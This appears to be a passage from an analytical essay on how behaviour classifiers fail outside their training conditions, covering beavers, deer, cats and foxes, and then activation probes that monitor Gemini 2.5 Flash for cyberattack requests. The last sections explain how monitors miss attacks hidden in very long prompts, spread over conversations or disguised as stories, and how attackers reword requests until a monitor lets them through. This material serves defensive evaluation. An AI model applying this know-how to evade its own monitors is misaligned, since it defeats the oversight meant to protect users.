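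### What each check can miss

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional observation | Wrong labels while someone is watching | Behaviour in the dark, underwater or away from people |
| Camera on the animal | Wrong labels during filming | Everything the animal does while the camera is off |
| GPS | "Resting" labels on an animal that is travelling | Confusion between behaviours that happen in one place |
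| Daily activity budget | Totals that are impossible for the species | Errors that cancel out, or correct totals at the wrong times |
| Reading flagged prompts | False alarms | Attacks that the monitor didn't flag |
| Reading a random sample of prompts | Common errors of both kinds | Rare attacks, unless the sample is very large |
| User reports | False alarms that annoy people | Missed attacks, which the attacker has no reason to report |

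Direct observation gives the most trustworthy labels, but only for moments an observer can reach. In *Energy-safety trade-offs differ between winter-adapted species of prey*, researchers filmed 21 collared wild porcupines, either just after releasing them or after finding them by radio. They fitted a random forest to the 15.3 hours of film and used it to label the rest of the recordings. This avoids the need for a proxy species, but the film averages about 44 minutes per animal, and a porcupine that has just been handled, or has a person nearby, may not behave as it does alone.

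Cameras mounted on animals remove the need for a human observer but use a lot of power, so some researchers switch them on only when something interesting seems to be happening. Rudd and colleagues describe cameras on northern elephant seals that recorded only when acceleration indicated foraging. If this footage were used to check a foraging classifier, it would reveal false alarms but not missed foraging, because the camera would have been off when the foraging was missed. Similarly, a developer who reads only the prompts a monitor flags won't find the ones it should have flagged but didn't.

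Some tags make later checks harder by classifying behaviour on board and storing only the result. Rudd and colleagues cite a design that used 27 times less energy than sending out the raw data, and almost 500 times less memory. These savings allow much longer recordings, but without the raw readings, nobody can go back and apply a better threshold.

### Where the 95% for beavers comes from

The most impressive figure for transfer between species in the wild is the 95% accuracy that Rudd and colleagues give for models trained on captive American beavers and tested on wild European ones. They cite a 2016 paper about the effects of tagging, but the figure probably comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *The Use of Acceleration to Code for Animal Behaviours* (Graf, Wilson and colleagues, 2015), which reports 95% accuracy on a different and easier test.

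The team glued loggers to the lower backs of 12 wild Eurasian beavers in Norway. To learn how each behaviour appears in the signal, they also observed four captive beavers, two North American and two Eurasian, and watched two more wild ones from a boat. They then picked out clear examples of each behaviour by eye, apparently from the wild beavers' recordings. The examples lasted ten seconds for walking and standing, and a minute for swimming, grooming and feeding. A random forest sorted these examples and some dives into six behaviours. The 95% is its cross-validated accuracy on the selected examples.

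The researchers therefore applied their knowledge of the signal from captive beavers to wild ones, not a frozen classifier. Selecting clear examples also leaves out the transitions and ambiguous movements that occur constantly in a full recording. The paper doesn't say whether the cross-validation kept each beaver's data together, so the forest may have been tested on animals whose data it was also trained on.

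The sample also seems to have been small. Ten examples of each of six behaviours make 60, and the forest's error on examples left out of its trees was 4.84%, which matches three mistakes in 62. If there were 62 examples, the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 86% to 99%.

The position of the logger also helped. Graf and colleagues attached each one 15 cm above the tail, where it recorded the angle of the back. A swimming beaver lies flat and a grooming beaver sits up and leans back, so the average reading on the most useful axis was 0.91 *g* for swimming and −0.15 *g* for grooming (1 *g* is the pull of gravity). A loose collar on a goat or an ibex separates postures much less cleanly. The beaver result shows that six behaviours can be told apart using data from a well-placed sensor, but it isn't evidence that a classifier fitted on one beaver species works on the other, and it shouldn't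 be compared with the 55% for transfer from goats to ibex.

### Roe deer, foxes and the hour of the day

Bar-Gera, Anderwald and colleagues point out in *Comparing the accuracy of machine learning methods*, a study of wild red deer, that most classifiers for hoofed animals were trained on captive animals, which may not be representative. In free-ranging roe deer, a random forest with five classes had an overall accuracy of about 90%. It classified the main behaviours fairly well, with 68–94% accuracy for foraging with the head down, running, walking and keeping still, but was only 34–38% accurate for grooming. Grooming takes up little of the day, so these errors have little effect on the overall figure.

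Grooming is hard to classify in other species as well. Dunford, Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying animal behaviours from accelerometers*, cite a puma classifier that was over 90% accurate for locomotion and 0% accurate for grooming. One explanation, which they take from the beaver paper, is that a grooming animal adopts many postures and moves without a fixed rhythm. If so, a few labelled minutes of grooming are unlikely to include all the forms it takes in the wild.

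The roe deer classifier also produced a plausible daily pattern. It indicated that the deer spent about twice as much time foraging, walking or running at dawn and dusk as they did by day or at night. A pattern like this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose deer are really active for 40% of the time at dusk and 20% at midday, and a classifier has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% for activity. It will report

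0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 34% at dusk, and

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 22% at midday.

Reported activity peaks at the right hour but rises by about half when true activity doubles. As long as the error rates stay constant through the day and recall exceeds the false-positive rate, the reported share rises whenever the true share does. The timing of a daily rhythm can therefore be right on a target even when the activity budget is wrong.

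The outcome was worse for foxes. In *Machine learning goes wild* (2020), Rast and colleagues used captive animals to infer the behaviour of wild ones. According to Dunford and colleagues, the models had been accurate in validation but were unreliable on wild foxes.

### Cats indoors and outdoors

Dunford and colleagues' own experiment with domestic cats shows how such a failure can arise. They filmed nine cats living indoors at an animal sanctuary in Northern Ireland and labelled 54 minutes of collar data as resting, walking, trotting, running, feeding, grooming or shaking the collar. They then fitted eight random forests, which differed in three choices about how to process the data:

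- *Variables.* The basic set had 13, such as tilt and vigour of movement. The extended set added eight that measured how much the signal varied over two seconds.
- *Time resolution.* The forests used either all 40 readings a second or averages over each second.
- *Balance.* The training data included either everything the team had labelled or at most 60 seconds of each behaviour. Without this cap, resting alone contributed over 2,000 seconds.

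Five other cats, which could roam outdoors, wore the same collars for a total of 13.7 days. Nobody filmed these cats, so a researcher examined the signal from the first 15 minutes of every hour, 75 hours in all, and assigned behaviours using rules based on the indoor cats. The team compared the resulting activity budgets with those from the random forests, using an *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 when two sets of figures are identical.

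| Readings | Variables | Training data | Mean F1 on indoor cats | Agreement outdoors, resting excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 a second | Extended | Capped | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 40 a second | Extended | All | 0.94 | Below 0.5 |
| 40 a second | Basic | Capped | 0.92 | 0.64–0.75 |
| 40 a second | Basic | All | 0.89 | Below 0.5 |
| 1 a second | Extended | Capped | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 1 a second | Basic | All | 0.66 | Below 0.5 |
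| 1 a second | Extended | All | 0.60 | 0.64–0.75 |
| 1 a second | Basic | Capped | 0.56 | Below 0.5 |

Performance indoors was a poor guide to performance outdoors. The second-best forest on indoor cats agreed poorly with the researcher on outdoor cats, while a forest with an F1 of only 0.60 indoors did moderately well. Capping the common behaviours helped in both pairs of forests that used 40 readings a second. This may be because the uncapped forests' predictions were biased towards the mixture of behaviours in the film, which needn't match the mixture outdoors.

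The top-ranked forest had an F1 of 1.00 for feeding and 0.98 for grooming on indoor cats. On outdoor cats, it assigned less than 0.04% of the time to these behaviours, or about 35 seconds a day, while the researcher estimated 42 minutes from the signal. The same forest with one-second averages came much closer to the researcher's estimates for both behaviours, although it was less accurate on indoor cats and somewhat overestimated walking. Dunford and colleagues conclude that the more detailed forest is probably unsuitable for free-roaming cats.

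They suggest that averaging suits slow, irregular movements such as grooming. Their indoor test may also have contributed, because they split the readings at random and, as with the goats and ibex, the test data contained near-copies of the training data. Averaging over a second makes neighbouring readings less alike, so the detailed forests could have gained most of their indoor advantage by memorising particular bouts of grooming by particular cats. Testing on indoor cats left out of training would have shown whether they had, before anyone collared an outdoor cat.

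One weakness of the outdoor check is that resting dominates the totals. With resting included, agreement was 0.999 for every forest, even those that agreed poorly on the other behaviours. The cats rested for about 22 hours a day, so a classifier that labelled every moment as resting would score about 0.995 on the researcher's average figures. Leaving out resting makes the check more demanding, but walking then accounts for half of what remains, so a forest that found almost no feeding or grooming could still score 0.76.

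The other weakness is that the researcher used the same signal as the forests. The researcher's rules were right 83% of the time on the indoor samples, where they could be checked against film. Where a movement produces a misleading signal, the researcher and a forest may make the same mistake, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. Comparing totals also can't show whether the researcher and the forest found grooming at the same times. Dunford and colleagues recommend checking predictions with cameras on the animals or direct observation, and preferably collecting the training data in the wild too.

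### Fewer behaviours and easier tests

Field results often look better than the 49–55% that frozen classifiers reached on wolves and ibex, partly because they come from easier tasks. The porcupine researchers also tracked snowshoe hares, using a decision tree an earlier team had built for that species. The tree distinguishes resting, hopping, sprinting and foraging, but the analysis combined the last three into "active", and the 97% accuracy the researchers cite is for recognising that combined state. This figure would not fall even if the tree mistook half of all foraging for hopping.

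Merging behaviours is sensible if the ecologist only needs to know when hares are active, but the accuracy measured on the merged categories doesn't apply to the finer ones. In the goat and ibex experiment, the classifier had to choose between nine behaviours, and one of its most common errors was labelling resting as standing. An ecologist who only needed to tell "still" from "moving" could have ignored that error.

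The kind of check matters as much as the number of behaviours. Dickinson and colleagues filmed every ibex whose behaviour they scored, including moments that were hard to classify. The beaver researchers scored selected examples, and the cat researchers scored daily totals. Both methods are less likely to reveal errors. The roe deer figures are harder to dismiss because they give a separate accuracy for each behaviour. They may reflect real success with four common and distinct activities, but they also show the most visible failure, on grooming.

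### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In the best-documented example from a language model in production, the prompts changed rather than the model. Kramár and colleagues built activation probes to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and short conversations, and set the thresholds on short prompts alone. Real users also send very long prompts, such as whole code repositories, and the standard probe designs almost completely failed on these.

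The simplest design, a linear probe, scores every token and takes the average. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages 5, so the probe flags it. If the user adds 900,000 tokens of code, the average falls to about −1 and the probe misses the request, although the request's own scores haven't changed.

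Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem, but a threshold that gives few false alarms on short prompts can then give very many on long ones. Suppose a probe scores every stretch of ten tokens, and a harmless stretch has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens will almost never cause a false alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of causing at least one, if the stretches are independent.

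The experiments showed both effects. A linear probe that took the highest value of a moving average missed under 2% of long attacks but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts. One design based on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of those prompts. For further experiments, the team selected a compromise that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, with learned weights, and uses the highest of these averages.

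The next table compares this probe with two earlier designs, with an earlier design trained on long prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to act as a classifier. An *attention* probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt.

| Test prompts | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
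| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Disguised as a story by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
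| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| About security, short | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 14.1% |

The new design reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88–99% to 3% without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory. But the improvement was specific to length. The selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over a conversation, even though it was trained on such conversations, and it was hardly better than the old attention probe on attacks disguised as stories.

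These error rates don't show how much of the original failure was due to a misplaced threshold. A separate, lower threshold for long prompts might have caught some of the missed attacks. It probably wouldn't have fixed the linear probe, because a hundred tokens shift an average over 900,000 by much less than ordinary variation in the code does.

The model stayed the same throughout, so these results don't show whether a probe still works after a model update. But they are useful context for the controlled model updates, because a new kind of prompt alone made a probe miss nearly every attack on the model it was fitted to.

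Kramár and colleagues combine all the error rates into one weighted total, in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count most. This total alone would have hidden the attention probe's failure on long attacks. The probe missed 88% of them, yet its total error was 3.5%, not far above the selected probe's 2.6%. Validation results were also of limited use for choosing a probe. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This lowered the total error on the test prompts by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with keeping a typical version, and the version that did best on the test prompts was often much better than the one they had kept.

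### From test sets to live traffic

Google has since put probes of this kind into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues describe the deployment as successful, but the error rates above come from prepared test sets, not from the deployed monitor.

The false-positive rates probably reflect production conditions better than the miss rates do. The ordinary short prompts included real user traffic, and the team took the training and test traffic from different Google products so that the two would differ somewhat. The long prompts were artificial, made by joining users' coding questions to public code. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks, and the team generated the conversations, so real attackers may write quite differently.

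Real attacks are also rare, so most alarms would be false. If a hypothetical 100 of a million short prompts were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues say they weight false alarms so heavily because attacks are rare.

One way to cope is a *cascade*, which uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for doubtful ones:

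1. Choose a lower and an upper threshold for the probe.
2. Treat prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful.
3. Send everything in between to a language model and accept its verdict.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the cascade had a lower total error than the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

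A cascade passes a prompt to the language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds, so it has two thresholds that can go wrong instead of one. It can't correct the probe's errors outside that range. If a linear probe scored a long attack below the lower threshold, for example, the attack would never reach the language model. Developers can detect some shifts in the scores without labels, by watching for a sudden change in the share of prompts between the thresholds. But that share can stay the same while attacks move below the lower threshold, so developers would still need to review a random sample of low-scoring prompts.

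Unlike beavers, attackers may try to evade a classifier, and they can keep rewording a request until the monitor lets it through. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt in this way. A monitor's recall can therefore fall after release even if the model, the probe and the ordinary users stay the same, and a random sample of traffic may contain too few attacks for the developer to notice the drop.
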